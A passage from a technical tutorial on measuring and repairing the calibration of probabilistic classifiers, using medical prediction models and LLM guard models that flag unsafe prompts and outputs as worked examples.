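The *observed-to-expected ratio* checks the mean prediction. It is the number of events divided by the sum of the predictions, so a value above 1 means the classifier underestimates risk on average. For ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, the ratio was 1.23 (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.29), which means there were 23% more malignant tumours than the model predicted.

The *calibration intercept* measures the same error in log odds. The evaluator fits a logistic regression of the form

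log odds of the event = α + log odds of the prediction,

and the intercept is α. ADNEX had an intercept of 0.81, which means multiplying the predicted odds by about 2.2. A predicted risk of 10% would become 20%.

To check the spread, the evaluator lets the regression rescale the log odds as well:

log odds of the event = α + β × (log odds of the prediction).

The *calibration slope* is β. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, because their log odds have to shrink to fit the outcomes, and a slope above 1 means they are too cautious. (A table in the supplement to the ADNEX paper reverses these meanings, but the main text is correct.) When Van Calster and colleagues doubled the log odds of the true probabilities in their simulation, the slope was 0.50, and when they divided them by 1.3, it was 1.31. ADNEX had a slope of 0.93 (interval 0.83 to 1.05), so the spread of its predictions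 was about right and the main fault was their overall level.

Neither the level nor the spread is enough alone. In the invented population of 1,000 AI outputs, the true probabilities are 5% for 800 outputs and 30% for 200. Four sets of predictions from earlier examples give these results:

| Predictions for the two groups | Observed-to-expected ratio | Calibration intercept | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|
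| 5% and 30% (true) | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2.5% and 40% (exaggerated) | 1.00 | 0 | 0.64 |
| 10% and 20% (timid) | 0.83 | −0.21 | 2.59 |
| 32% and 79% (trained on balanced classes) | 0.24 | −2.20 | 1.00 |

The exaggerated predictions raised the IDI and the category-free NRI without changing the AUC or the average prediction, but their calibration slope of 0.64 shows the exaggeration. Training on balanced classes leaves the slope at exactly 1, and the error appears only in the ratio and the intercept.

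### The calibration plot

A classifier can pass both checks even when almost all of its predicted probabilities are wrong. Suppose it predicts risks of 10%, 50% and 90% for three groups of 100 cases each, and the observed frequencies are 15%, 40% and 95%. It predicts 150 events and 150 occur. The slope is exactly 1, because the errors at the two ends pull the fitted line in opposite directions. Yet a doctor who treats patients with a predicted risk above 12% would wrongly leave the lowest group untreated.

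A *calibration plot*, or reliability diagram, shows such errors. The evaluator sorts the cases by prediction, divides them into groups, usually five or ten of equal size, and plots the event frequency in each group against its average prediction. If calibration is perfect, every point lies on the diagonal. The classifier underestimates risk where points lie above the diagonal and overestimates it where they lie below. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, advises placing each point at the group's average prediction rather than the middle of its range, which can be misleading when the predictions are unevenly spread.

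Dividing the ADNEX data into ten groups puts about 89 women in each. If half of a group have cancer, the 95% interval for the frequency of cancer extends roughly ten percentage points either way, so a point can be well off the diagonal by chance. The plot also depends on how the women are grouped. Van Calster and colleagues prefer a smooth curve with confidence intervals, obtained by regressing the outcome flexibly on the prediction. The curve for ADNEX was almost entirely above the diagonal, so the model underestimated risk over almost the whole range.

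Moderate calibration is a sensible standard because it prevents both failures that Hoessly describes. Every case flagged at a threshold of 10% has a prediction of at least 10%. If the predictions match the frequencies, the event rate averages at least 10% among flagged cases and less than 10% among unflagged ones. In expectation, using the classifier is then no worse than flagging every case or none.

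Significance tests are a poor substitute for the calibration plot. The Hosmer–Lemeshow test, long popular in medicine, checks whether the grouped data deviate from the diagonal by more than chance would explain. It often misses serious miscalibration in a small sample and detects differences too small to matter in a very large one. Its p-value also does not show whether the predictions are too high or too low.

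### Subgroups

Suppose a classifier predicts a 5% chance of danger for each of 400 English outputs and 400 French ones, and that 8 of the English outputs and 32 of the French ones are dangerous. The overall rate is 40 in 800, or 5%, so this point is on the diagonal. But the rate is 2% for the English outputs and 8% for the French ones. A reviewer with a threshold of 6% would read none of these outputs, although she would want to read all the French ones.

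Separate plots for each language would reveal the problem. Van Calster and colleagues plot ADNEX's calibration separately for women before and after menopause, and they recommend such plots to check whether a model is fair to particular groups. Lane describes a *grouping diagram*, which splits the cases in each bin into the two groups whose event frequencies differ most. The diagram can uncover a subgroup that nobody thought to check, but it requires each case's features.

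Evaluators cannot check calibration in every subgroup. Strong calibration would require the model to be fully correct given its predictors, which Van Calster and colleagues consider practically unachievable. The realistic approach is to choose in advance a few subgroups where miscalibration would do harm and there are enough events to measure it.

### How many events the checks need

Early recommendations were to validate a model on at least 100 to 200 events. If one message in 2,000 is an event, finding that many requires labelling 200,000 to 400,000 randomly chosen messages.

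Even with about 100 events, the estimated calibration slope can be very uncertain. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models*, Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and Riley (2026) used data from GUSTO, a large study of heart attack patients. They fitted a model for death within 30 days to 1,231 patients, of whom 99 died, and tested it on 1,717 others, of whom 95 died. The calibration slope was 1.13, which suggests cautious predictions, but the 95% interval ran from 0.91 to 1.34.

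That interval treats the model as fixed. Another development sample of the same size would have produced different coefficients, and including this uncertainty widens the interval to between 0.67 and 1.58. The narrower interval is the relevant one for a hospital about to install this particular model, but the wider one matters to anyone who expects to retrain it regularly, since the next version's predictions could be noticeably too extreme or too close to the average even if the method stays the same.

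Uncertainty from model development accounted for 78% of the total variance of the calibration slope but only 12% of the total variance of the Brier score. A precise Brier score therefore does not guarantee that the next version of the model will be similarly calibrated.

### The expected calibration error

Machine-learning researchers often reduce the plot to one number. The *expected calibration error* (ECE) is

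ECE = Σ (*n*ᵍ/*n*) × |mean prediction in bin *g* − event frequency in bin *g*|,

where *n*ᵍ is the number of cases in bin *g* and *n* is the total. This is an estimate. As *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) defines it, the underlying quantity uses no bins and compares each predicted probability with the event frequency among all cases that receive it.

The exaggerated predictions for the population with four levels of risk provide an example:

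| Prediction | Outputs | Expected by the classifier | Dangerous | Gap | Share of outputs × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 400 | 4 | 12 | 0.02 | 0.008 |
| 4% | 300 | 12 | 18 | 0.02 | 0.006 |
| 25% | 200 | 50 | 30 | 0.10 | 0.020 |
| 60% | 100 | 60 | 40 | 0.20 | 0.020 |

The ECE is the sum of the last column, 0.054. On average, the predictions are about five percentage points off.

The ECE depends on the choice of bins. Ten bins of equal width put the predictions of 1% and 4% together, which makes no difference because both are too low. Three bins of equal width put the prediction of 25% in the same bin as well. The predictions in that bin add up to 66 dangerous outputs and there are 60, so the underestimates and overestimates nearly cancel out. The ECE falls to 0.026, less than half the previous value, even though the predictions haven't changed.

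*Calibration through the Lens of Interpretability* (2024) gives an example in which the cancellation is complete. Half the cases in a bin have a prediction of 0.35 and half have 0.65, and the event frequency is 0.5. The bin contributes nothing to the ECE, although the predictions are off by 0.15. (This assumes that the frequency is 0.5 in each half. If it were 0.35 in one half and 0.65 in the other, the predictions would be perfect, and the bin would look just the same.)

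More bins reduce the cancellation but leave fewer cases in each, so chance has more influence on the frequencies. *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions* (2022) argues that binned measures cannot avoid this trade-off. Evaluators must also choose between bins of equal width and bins with equal numbers of cases, both described in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024). When events are rare, nearly every case falls in the lowest equal-width bin, while equal-count bins may mix the few high predictions with many low ones. *Calibrate* (2022) warns that the number and type of bins can drastically change both the diagram and the ECE. Two ECEs are therefore comparable only if the evaluators used the same bins, and preferably the same cases.

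Chance also raises the ECE, because a gap in either direction counts as an error. After recalibration, ADNEX had an ECE of 0.017, but the 95% interval ran from 0.019 to 0.050. The estimate is below the interval because Van Calster and colleagues obtained the interval by resampling the data, and each resample added more noise.

*Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions* proposes cumulative measures that need no bins. The evaluator sorts the cases by prediction and keeps a running total of outcomes minus predictions. In the table, the total rises to +14 after the two lowest levels and then falls to −26. Divided by the number of cases, the largest distance from zero is 0.026 and the range from highest to lowest is 0.040. The range is the better measure here because it includes both the underestimates and the overestimates.

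According to Lane, the most common version of the ECE considers only the class to which the model gives the highest probability, and compares that probability with how often the class is correct. Suppose a classifier predicts a 10% probability of the event for 500 cases, of which 15% are events, and a 90% probability for another 500, of which 95% are events. The more likely class always has a predicted probability of 90%, and it is correct for 85% of the first group and 95% of the second, or 90% overall. This version of the ECE is therefore 0, although the predicted probability of the event is five percentage points too low in both groups.

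### Why a perfect ECE can be worthless

*Calibrated Top-1 Uncertainty estimates for classification by score based models* (2019) points out that a forecaster who always predicts the base rate has an ECE of zero. This is the ECE's most serious fault, and no choice of bins removes it. In the ADNEX data, such a forecaster would give each of the 894 women a 48.5% risk of cancer. Its ECE would be better than ADNEX's 0.091, but its forecasts would not help a surgeon decide which women need the advanced operation.

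The Brier score also depends on how well a classifier separates cases with different risks, and it correctly ranks ADNEX (0.133) ahead of the constant forecast (0.250). A team that chose among classifiers by ECE alone could improve its ECE by making the predictions less informative. It should choose by a proper score, then use the calibration plot to see where, if anywhere, the chosen classifier's probabilities need correcting.

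### Three ways to repair the predictions

A developer can repair calibration without retraining the classifier. Using the classifier's predictions and the actual outcomes for a set of labelled cases, the developer fits a function that turns each prediction into a corrected one.

*Platt scaling*, which statisticians call logistic recalibration, uses the same regression as the calibration slope. The developer converts each prediction to log odds, fits α and β, and then applies

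corrected log odds = α + β × (original log odds)

to every new case. For the exaggerated predictions of 2.5% and 40%, the fit gives α = −0.59 and β = 0.64. The log odds of 40% are −0.41, which become −0.85, or 30%. Those of 2.5% are −3.66, which become −2.94, or 5%. Here the correction is perfect because two numbers are enough to move two groups to the right place. With more levels of risk, Platt scaling corrects the overall level and spread but cannot straighten a calibration curve that bends in other ways. The order of the predictions stays the same as long as β is positive, so the AUC does not change.

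*Temperature scaling* is simpler still and is popular for neural networks. The developer divides the log odds by a single number *T*, the temperature, chosen to give the best log score on the labelled cases. This is Platt scaling with α = 0 and β = 1/*T*. A temperature above 1 moves predictions towards 50%, and one below 1 moves them away from it.

Temperature scaling works well when the predictions are too extreme on both sides of 50%. When events are rare, it can move some predictions in the wrong direction. For the predictions of 2.5% and 40%, the best temperature is about 1.2, which changes them to 4.7% and 41.7%. This improves the lower prediction but makes the higher one, which was already too high, slightly worse. The log score improves from 0.293 to 0.287, while the Brier score worsens from 0.0825 to 0.0828. Temperature scaling also cannot undo the effect of training on balanced classes,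 because it keeps every prediction on the same side of 50%. For example, no temperature can turn 79% into 30%.

*Isotonic regression* assumes only that a higher prediction should never mean a lower risk. Suppose a developer has four groups of 100 labelled outputs:

| Original prediction | Dangerous outputs in 100 | Corrected prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2 | 2% |
| 10% | 9 | 7.5% |
| 20% | 6 | 7.5% |
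| 40% | 30 | 30% |

The method starts with the observed frequencies. The drop from 9% to 6% violates the assumption, so the method merges those two groups and gives both their average, 7.5%. It repeats this until no frequency is lower than the one before. The result is a rising step function that can follow a curve of almost any shape.

Isotonic regression's flexibility has drawbacks. Merging groups creates ties, which can lower the AUC if the original order was right. If none of the outputs with the lowest predictions happens to be dangerous, their corrected prediction is exactly 0, and a single later dangerous output with that prediction makes the log score infinite. However, isotonic regression can correct a classifier that outputs only 0 and 1, which Platt and temperature scaling cannot do directly because the log odds of 0 and 1 are infinite.

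All three methods need cases with known outcomes, drawn from the population in which people will use the classifier. Temperature scaling fits one number and Platt scaling two, so they can work with fewer events than isotonic regression, which in effect estimates a separate frequency for each step. None of them corrects errors that differ between subgroups with the same prediction, because English and French outputs of 5% would receive the same new value. A separate correction for each language would solve this, but each language would then need enough events of its own.

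### Keeping the data apart

The developer should not fit the correction to the training data, where a model's predictions usually look better than they are. For an ordinary logistic regression, the calibration intercept on the training data is always 0 and the slope always 1, however badly the model has overfitted, so Platt scaling fitted to those data would leave the predictions unchanged.

Fitting the correction on the test set causes the opposite problem, because the correction then passes the test by construction. After Platt scaling, the calibration intercept is 0 and the calibration slope is 1 on the cases used for the fit. With isotonic regression, every corrected value equals the observed frequency among the cases that receive it, so the calibration looks perfect even if the original predictions were random numbers. The usual solution is to split the data into three parts, for training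 the classifier, fitting the correction and testing the result.

### The ovarian tumour model after recalibration

Van Calster and colleagues fitted and tested their recalibration of ADNEX, essentially Platt scaling, on the same 894 women, so the observed-to-expected ratio of 1.000, intercept of 0.000 and slope of 1.000 that they report afterwards are not evidence that it worked. The gain in the log score is mostly real, though. The log-likelihood (the log score summed over all cases, with the sign reversed) rose by 33, whereas fitting two unnecessary parameters would raise it by about 1 on average.

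| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.911 | 0.911 |
| Log score (lower is better) | 0.414 | 0.377 |
| Scaled Brier score | 0.469 | 0.526 |
| ECE (lower is better) | 0.091 | 0.017 |
| Net benefit at 10% | 0.443 | 0.444 |
| Accuracy at 10% | 0.794 | 0.691 |
| Balanced accuracy at 10% | 0.799 | 0.700 |
| F1 at 10% | 0.818 | 0.756 |

Every measure the paper lists as strictly proper improved. Six of the seven improper measures that summarise the flags in one number became worse, including balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of events and non-events classified correctly. The seventh, the diagnostic odds ratio, improved from 37 to 43. This ratio is the odds of cancer among flagged women divided by the odds among unflagged women.

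The measures conflict because recalibration raised the predictions while the threshold stayed at 10%. By a rough calculation, a corrected risk of 10% corresponds to an original prediction of about 4%, so recalibration had the same effect on who was flagged as lowering the old threshold to 4%. Accuracy and F1 give the additional unnecessary operations more weight than a 10% threshold implies, so a team that judged the repair by either measure would have gone back to the original predictions, which were too low.

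### An intensive-care model in new hospitals

Uddin, Bhuiyan and Orpita tested a repair on entirely separate data in *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026). Their neural network predicts whether patients who have been in intensive care for 48 hours will die in hospital. They trained it on 14,172 stays at a hospital in Boston, with roughly equal numbers of deaths and survivors in each batch, although only about 13% of patients died. A network that fitted these balanced batches perfectly would give odds of death about 6.6 times too high, so a patient with a true risk of 10% would get a prediction of 42%.

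The researchers then applied the network, without retraining, to 54,696 stays in 205 other American hospitals, where 11.9% of patients died. The network ranked these patients fairly well, with an AUC of 0.809, but its probabilities, taken literally, were worse than predicting 11.9% for everyone. Its Brier score was 0.174, while the constant prediction would have scored 0.105.

Fitting Platt scaling to 3,037 other stays from the Boston hospital, with the original mix of deaths and survivors, lowered the Brier score in the external hospitals to 0.088. The correction used no data from those hospitals. Most of the error came from the balanced training, which had shifted the odds in the same way at every hospital, so a correction fitted in Boston could remove it.

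The rest of the error remained. The table compares the recalibrated network's results on three Boston test sets, two of them from later years, with its results elsewhere. The scaled Brier scores are calculated from the published Brier scores and death rates.

| After recalibration | Boston test sets | External hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.878 to 0.900 | 0.809 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.073 to 0.085 | 0.088 |
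| Scaled Brier score | 0.29 to 0.34 | 0.16 |
| Calibration intercept | within 0.05 of 0 | −0.08 |
| Calibration slope | 0.90 to 0.98 | 0.72 |

A slope of 0.72 means the predictions were still too extreme outside Boston. When the predicted odds of death for two patients differed by a factor of ten, the actual odds differed by a factor of about five. The average predicted risk was nearly right, so an evaluator who checked only the observed-to-expected ratio would have missed this problem.

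A likely reason is that the network had less information, because the external hospitals recorded some measurements much less often. For example, 65% of stays had a score for level of consciousness, compared with 99% in Boston. When a model separates patients less well, its predictions should be less spread out, but the correction from Boston kept the spread that suited Boston. The competing model, a combination of many decision trees, had a better slope (0.84) but an intercept of −0.40, so its predicted odds were about 1.5 times too high.

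Uddin and colleagues conclude that each new setting would need its own recalibration before use. With a death rate of 11.9%, a hospital needs about 840 stays to observe 100 deaths. Of the 205 hospitals, 90 had fewer than 100 stays or fewer than 10 deaths in the data. Such hospitals would have to pool their records with similar ones or wait several years. Correcting only the intercept requires data on fewer deaths, but the intercept contributed little to the miscalibration across these hospitals overall.

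## Comparing classifiers that flag dangerous outputs

A *guard model* is a classifier that labels prompts to an AI system, or its outputs, as safe or unsafe. Guards have the same weakness as the intensive-care network, because developers fit and test them on one mix of cases and use them on another. The two mixes usually differ much more than those of two hospitals, since test sets for guards often contain about as many dangerous cases as harmless ones and real traffic hardly ever does.

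### How a guard produces a probability

Most current guards are language models that developers have trained further to answer one question with one word. A language model chooses its next token (a word or part of a word) by giving every token in its vocabulary a weight. To get a probability from a guard, an evaluator looks only at the weights of the tokens "safe" and "unsafe" and rescales them to add up to 1. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, write this as

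*p* = exp(*z*ᵤ)/(exp(*z*ₛ) + exp(*z*ᵤ)),

where *z*ᵤ and *z*ₛ are the model's raw scores for "unsafe" and "safe". If the model gives "unsafe" a 57% chance of being the next token, "safe" 3% and all other tokens together 40%, the guard's probability is 0.57/0.60 = 0.95. The log odds are simply *z*ᵤ − *z*ₛ, which makes it easy to apply Platt scaling.

Training a language model to predict the right token amounts to minimising the log score. Because that score is strictly proper, training moves the guard model's predicted probabilities towards the true ones, but only for data with the same base rate, labels and kinds of text as the training set.

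Some guards return only a label, and some services hide the token weights. In either case, the user has only a label, which can only be read as a probability of 0 or 1, so the guard's ECE equals its error rate. *CorrectGuard* (2026) shows this for three guards. The 20-billion-parameter version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard labelled 69.3% of the test cases correctly, which gives an ECE of 0.307. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard had an accuracy of 67.9% and an ECE of 0.321.

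When a guard outputs only a label, treated as a probability of 0 or 1, its Brier score equals its error rate and its log score is infinite after a single mistake. Proper scoring rules therefore provide no more information than accuracy. Because accuracy counts false positives and false negatives equally, it makes more sense to judge the guard as a decision rule, by its true and false positives and its net benefit.

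A developer who needs probabilities from such a guard can train a second model to estimate how likely each label is to be correct. In *CorrectGuard*, the best of these models lowered the ECE for gpt-oss-safeguard from 0.307 to 0.206. Running the guard repeatedly and using the frequency of each verdict as its probability is less promising, at least for guards that write out their reasoning first. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, Na (2026) had one such guard generate its reasoning again, and only 2.5% of its verdicts on text changed, so nearly every text would get a frequency of 0 or 1.

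### What calibration tests have found

Liu and colleagues tested nine guards on 12 public datasets in 2024, so their results are a baseline for older guards. They used the common version of the expected calibration error (ECE), which uses only the guard's confidence in the label it chose. Guards such as Llama Guard 3 (from Meta) and WildGuard made most of their predictions with a confidence above 90%. WildGuard had the lowest average ECE for prompts (14.4%), and MD-Judge had the lowest for responses (11.4%).

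Under *jailbreak* attacks, which are prompts written to get around an AI system's safety training, WildGuard classified prompts with an F1 of 92.8% but had an ECE of 34.9%. If both published figures are correct, most of the calibration error comes from WildGuard having too little confidence in correct labels. An F1 of 92.8% means that at least 86.6% of the labels were right, whatever the mix of prompts, so overconfidence can contribute at most 13.4 percentage points. The ECE does not distinguish underconfidence from overconfidence, although they need opposite corrections.

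Simple recalibration methods helped only a little. Liu and colleagues fitted temperature scaling on one small dataset and applied it to the others. When the guard models classified responses, this lowered the average expected calibration error (ECE) of eight of the nine models by at most 3.3 percentage points, but raised MD-Judge's from 11.4% to 14.5%.

Another method, *contextual calibration*, needs no labelled data. The developer gives the guard model a blank prompt and divides its later probabilities by the ones it gave for the blank. WildGuard gave a blank prompt a 99.5% probability of being safe, so the correction multiplies its odds of "unsafe" by 199. Its expected calibration error fell from 6.3% to 0.1% on a set of harmful requests, but rose from 33.8% to 58.7% on OpenAI's moderation dataset. Pushing every prediction towards "unsafe" makes a model look well calibrated on a test set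 where nearly everything is unsafe.

Newer guards are not clearly better. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, compared 13 guards on seven datasets. These are the averages for six of them:

| Guard | ECE | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 0.088 | 0.085 | 0.33 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.095 | 0.098 | 0.47 |
| WildGuard 7B | 0.109 | 0.104 | 0.48 |
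| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 0.118 | 0.108 | 0.35 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 0.127 | 0.127 | 1.69 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.138 | 0.113 | 0.48 |
| Always 50% | depends on base rate | 0.250 | 0.69 |

LLaDA-Guard, which comes first on all three measures, is Lek and colleagues' own model, so an independent test would be welcome. Llama Guard 4's Brier score is only moderately worse than the others, but its log score is surprisingly bad, far worse than that of a forecaster who always predicts 50%. It must sometimes have been almost certain of the wrong label. If such errors accounted for its whole Brier score, then in a typical one it would have given the correct label a probability of roughly one in 600,000. The ECE gives no sign of these errors, and even ranks Llama Guard 4 ahead of Qwen3Guard.

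The ranking of guards by ECE also changes between datasets. On OpenAI's moderation data, Llama Guard 3 had an ECE of 0.07 and Qwen3Guard 0.27. On BeaverTails, a question-and-answer dataset, the figures were 0.27 and 0.12. The two guards probably set the boundary between safe and unsafe in different places, and each dataset's labels fit one of them better. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) reports that *semantic robustness* training, which aims to make a guard's verdicts depend on meaning rather than wording, cut the ECE of Llama Guard models by 35% to 40%. However, the larger version of Llama Guard 3 still had an ECE of 0.23 on BeaverTails.

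ECE values also differ between papers. For WildGuard on ToxicChat, a set of real chatbot prompts, Liu and colleagues report an ECE of 19.8% and Lek and colleagues report 8.0%. Different bins or different instructions to the guard could explain the difference.

A guard can also give good probabilities for a different event from the one a developer wants to predict. Lek and colleagues paired each of 250 safe responses with both a safe prompt and an unsafe one. The share of responses that Qwen3Guard flagged was 42 percentage points higher with the unsafe prompts. A developer who wants the probability that an output is dangerous would then get a score that partly reflects whether the prompt was dangerous.

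The choice of event matters even more when guards have to predict how an unfinished reply will turn out. In *ProbGuard*, Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026) stopped language models after ten tokens and had them complete each reply 16 times to measure how often the result was unsafe. Averaged over nine combinations of model and dataset, the Brier score was 0.19 for Qwen3Guard, 0.20 for gpt-oss-safeguard, 0.31 for Llama Guard 3 and 0.52 for a *linear probe*, a small classifier that uses the internal activations of the model it monitors. Always predicting 50% would score 0.25 at worst. ProbGuard scored 0.03, but its developers had trained it for this task, while ordinary guards normally see a finished reply. The results show how inaccurate a guard's probabilities can be on a new task, but are weak evidence of how accurate they are on the usual one.

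### A familiar measure in a new place

Published tests of guards do not appear to use the NRI or the IDI, so the warning about these statistics applies to guards by inference. However, evaluators do use two closely related measures.

The first is accuracy on a test set in which half the outputs are dangerous. On such a set, accuracy is the average of the true-positive rate and 1 minus the false-positive rate, so when a new guard replaces an old one, the change in accuracy is exactly half the two-category NRI. It has the same fault as the NRI, because it weights the two errors by a base rate of 50% regardless of the threshold and the share of dangerous outputs in real traffic.

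A second measure is the expected calibration error (ECE) calculated separately for harmful and harmless cases. *Safety-Flag* (2026) does this for general-purpose language models that act as moderators. Llama-3.1-8B, which flagged too much, had an ECE of 0.030 on harmful items and 0.730 on harmless ones. OLMo-2-7B had the lowest overall ECE but missed more harmful items than any other model, which the overall figure did not reflect.

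The separate figures are useful for seeing which kind of error dominates, but they do not measure calibration. Among harmful items the event frequency is 1 in every bin. If the ECE compares predictions with the frequency of events, it is then 1 minus the mean prediction. Among harmless items, it is the mean prediction. So

ECE among events + ECE among non-events = 1 − discrimination slope,

and a fall in this sum is the IDI. In the invented population of 1,000 outputs, the true probabilities of 5% and 30% give 0.800 + 0.089 = 0.889. The exaggerated predictions of 0 and 1 give 0.400 + 0.156 = 0.556, which looks much better. (*Safety-Flag* compares confidence with correctness instead, for which the equation need not hold exactly, but in this example the numbers come out the same.)

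### An old and a new guard on a million outputs

Suppose a company's old guard flags 80% of dangerous outputs and 0.5% of harmless ones. A new guard flags 90% and 1.5%. The NRI is 0.10 − 0.01 = +0.09. In a million outputs, of which 1,000 are dangerous, the two guards would do the following:

| | Old guard | New guard | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous outputs flagged | 800 | 900 | +100 |
| Harmless outputs flagged | 4,995 | 14,985 | +9,990 |
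| Share of flags that are correct | 13.8% | 5.7% | |
| Net benefit per million, threshold 5% | 537 | 111 | −426 |
| Net benefit per million, threshold 0.5% | 775 | 825 | +50 |
| Accuracy on a half-dangerous test set | 89.75% | 94.25% | +4.5 points |

With a threshold of 5%, the company accepts up to 19 false positives for each extra dangerous output it catches. The new guard adds about 100 false positives for each extra catch, so the company should keep the old guard. With a threshold of 0.5%, the company accepts up to 199, so the new guard is better. The two guards are about equal at a threshold of 1%.

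A company that sends flags to a small team of reviewers might well use a threshold near 5%. If a flag triggers a second, slower classifier instead, a threshold of 0.5% or lower is reasonable. The NRI is +0.09 in both situations, but it would be right only for a threshold equal to the base rate, 0.1%.

Part of the difference may come from the guards' cut-offs rather than their quality. The new guard flags nearly three times as many outputs, and the old one would also catch more dangerous outputs if its developers lowered its cut-off. If both return scores, the company can set the new guard's cut-off so that it flags 0.5% of harmless outputs, as the old one does. If the new guard then catches more than 80% of dangerous outputs, it is better at separating dangerous outputs from harmless ones at that false-positive rate, and the company can decide separately which cut-off to use.

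Classifiers with similar AUCs can perform very differently at a low false-positive rate. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, fitted linear probes to 12 small language models, using only 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts for each. The best method had an average AUC of 0.982 and caught 79.7% of harmful prompts while flagging 1% of harmless ones. A deployed guard with 9 billion parameters had an AUC of 0.94 but caught only 30% at the same false-positive rate.

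At those rates, each detector wrongly flags 9,990 of the million outputs. At a 5% threshold, the probe has a net benefit of 797 − 526 = 271 per million and the guard has 300 − 526 = −226, so using the guard at this cut-off would be worse than flagging nothing. This assumes that the rates on test prompts hold in real traffic, an assumption that favors both detectors.

The cut-off needs rechecking whenever the underlying model changes. Llorente-Saguer took a probe fitted to the original version of Gemma-3, a Google model, and applied it to the version trained to follow instructions. Its AUC was 0.057 lower than that of a probe fitted to the instruction-trained version, but at a 1% false-positive rate it caught 17.5% of harmful prompts, while the other probe caught 75.1%.

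### From a test-set score to a real probability

Suppose that a guard is well calibrated on a test set that is half dangerous, and that it gives an output a score of 0.95. The odds are 0.95/0.05 = 19. Since the test set contains equal numbers of dangerous and harmless outputs, this means that a dangerous output is 19 times as likely as a harmless one to get this score. In traffic with one dangerous output in 1,000, an output picked at random has odds of 1 to 999 of being dangerous. Bayes' theorem multiplies the two:

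19 × 1/999 = 0.019, which is a probability of about 1.9%.

This is the same correction as for training on balanced classes. For any test-set base rate *b*₀ and real base rate *b*, it is

real odds = test-set odds × [*b*/(1 − *b*)]/[*b*₀/(1 − *b*₀)].

The guard built by Lek and colleagues measures how much more likely a text is given the label "unsafe" than given the label "safe". It converts the result into a probability by assuming that both labels are equally common. A company that knows its own base rate can replace that assumption by subtracting a constant from the log-odds. The constant is 6.9 if about one text in 1,000 is unsafe.

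| Score on a half-dangerous test set | Probability when 1 output in 1,000 is dangerous |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% |
| 0.90 | 0.9% |
| 0.95 | 1.9% |
| 0.98 | 4.7% |
| 0.99 | 9.0% |
| 0.999 | 50% |

The usual cut-off of 0.5 therefore corresponds to a real threshold of 0.1%, and a threshold of 5% requires a cut-off just above 0.98. The thresholds a review team is likely to choose all lie in the top few hundredths of the scale, where many guards put most of their flags. An ECE with ten equal bins puts all scores from 0.9 to 1 into one bin, although they correspond to real probabilities from 0.9% to near certainty. Small errors in the score also matter far more in this range. If a guard reports 0.999 when 0.99 would be correct, the error is less than 0.01 on the test set but 41 percentage points in traffic.

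The correction assumes that traffic differs from the test set only in its mix of dangerous and harmless outputs, and that scores within each group are distributed as they were on the test set. This is doubtful for harmless outputs, because test sets often contain harmless text chosen to look dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a mosquito. If only a tenth of harmless traffic resembles that text and the rest never scores near 0.95, a dangerous output is 190 times as likely as a harmless one to get this score. The probability that an output with this score is dangerous is then 16%, not 1.9%. The correction is a good first estimate, but an estimate from labelled traffic should replace it as soon as there is enough.

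### Doubtful labels

The calculations so far assume that every output is labelled correctly. Labelling errors that hardly matter on a balanced test set can badly distort a measurement on real traffic. Suppose 1,000 of a million outputs are dangerous, and labellers recognise all of them but also call 1% of the harmless ones dangerous. They then label 10,990 outputs as dangerous, 9,990 of them wrongly. A perfect guard, which flags exactly the 1,000 dangerous outputs, would appear to have a true-positive rate of 9%. With the same labellers and a test set that is half dangerous, its apparent rate would be 99%.

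Disagreements between labellers are much larger than 1%. Huang and colleagues had three large language models judge responses that a dataset's annotators had already labelled. Of the responses labelled safe, GPT-5 called 41% unsafe, Gemini 3 Pro 39% and DeepSeek-R1 49%. Huang and colleagues treat the dataset's labels as correct, but a gap this large suggests that the judges and the annotators used different definitions of "unsafe".

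*HarmMetric Eval* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) found that researchers define harm differently when they instruct language models to judge responses. Some ask only whether a response promotes harm. Others also require that it answer the request and contain specific details. A reply that begins with "Sure" but offers nothing usable counts as harmful only under the first definition. Language models tended to overrate the harm in such replies even when instructed to treat them as harmless.

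To get cleaner labels, *ForeSight* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) keeps only the cases on which three language models, acting as judges, all agree. This removes many labelling errors but also the borderline cases, where guards make most of their mistakes. Guards will therefore probably perform worse on real traffic than the rates measured on the remaining cases suggest.

### Very few events

The results of Wang and colleagues also show how scarce events can make a classifier hard to evaluate. ForeSight uses a language model's activations after its first token to predict whether the reply will be harmful. On one dataset, with replies from Qwen3-8B, it had an F1 of 83.1, compared with 56.6 for the next best method, Llama Guard 3. If the F1 is an average over the two classes, the published figures fit a test set of 94 replies with a single harmful one, which both methods caught. ForeSight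 wrongly flagged one harmless reply and Llama Guard 3 wrongly flagged nine. A third classifier flagged nothing and had the same accuracy as ForeSight, 98.9%. One harmful reply is too few to estimate a true-positive rate, though ForeSight also does well on most of the other datasets.

Measuring a false-positive rate also takes many cases. Lek and colleagues tested guards on harmless prompts that contain suspicious words, in groups of about 113. One additional false positive in a group raises the rate by 0.9 percentage points, equivalent to almost 9,000 more flags per million outputs.

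A company comparing two guards can avoid most of the labelling by sampling only the outputs that one guard flags and the other doesn't. All other outputs contribute equally to both net benefits. If the new guard in the example flags everything that the old one does and 10,090 outputs more, the company can label a random 2,000 of those. About 20 will be dangerous, compared with about two in a random 2,000 drawn from all traffic. The estimated event rate is then 1%, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.6% to 1.5%. This is well below a threshold of 5% and just above one of 0.5%, so the old guard has the higher net benefit at the first threshold and the new guard at the second.

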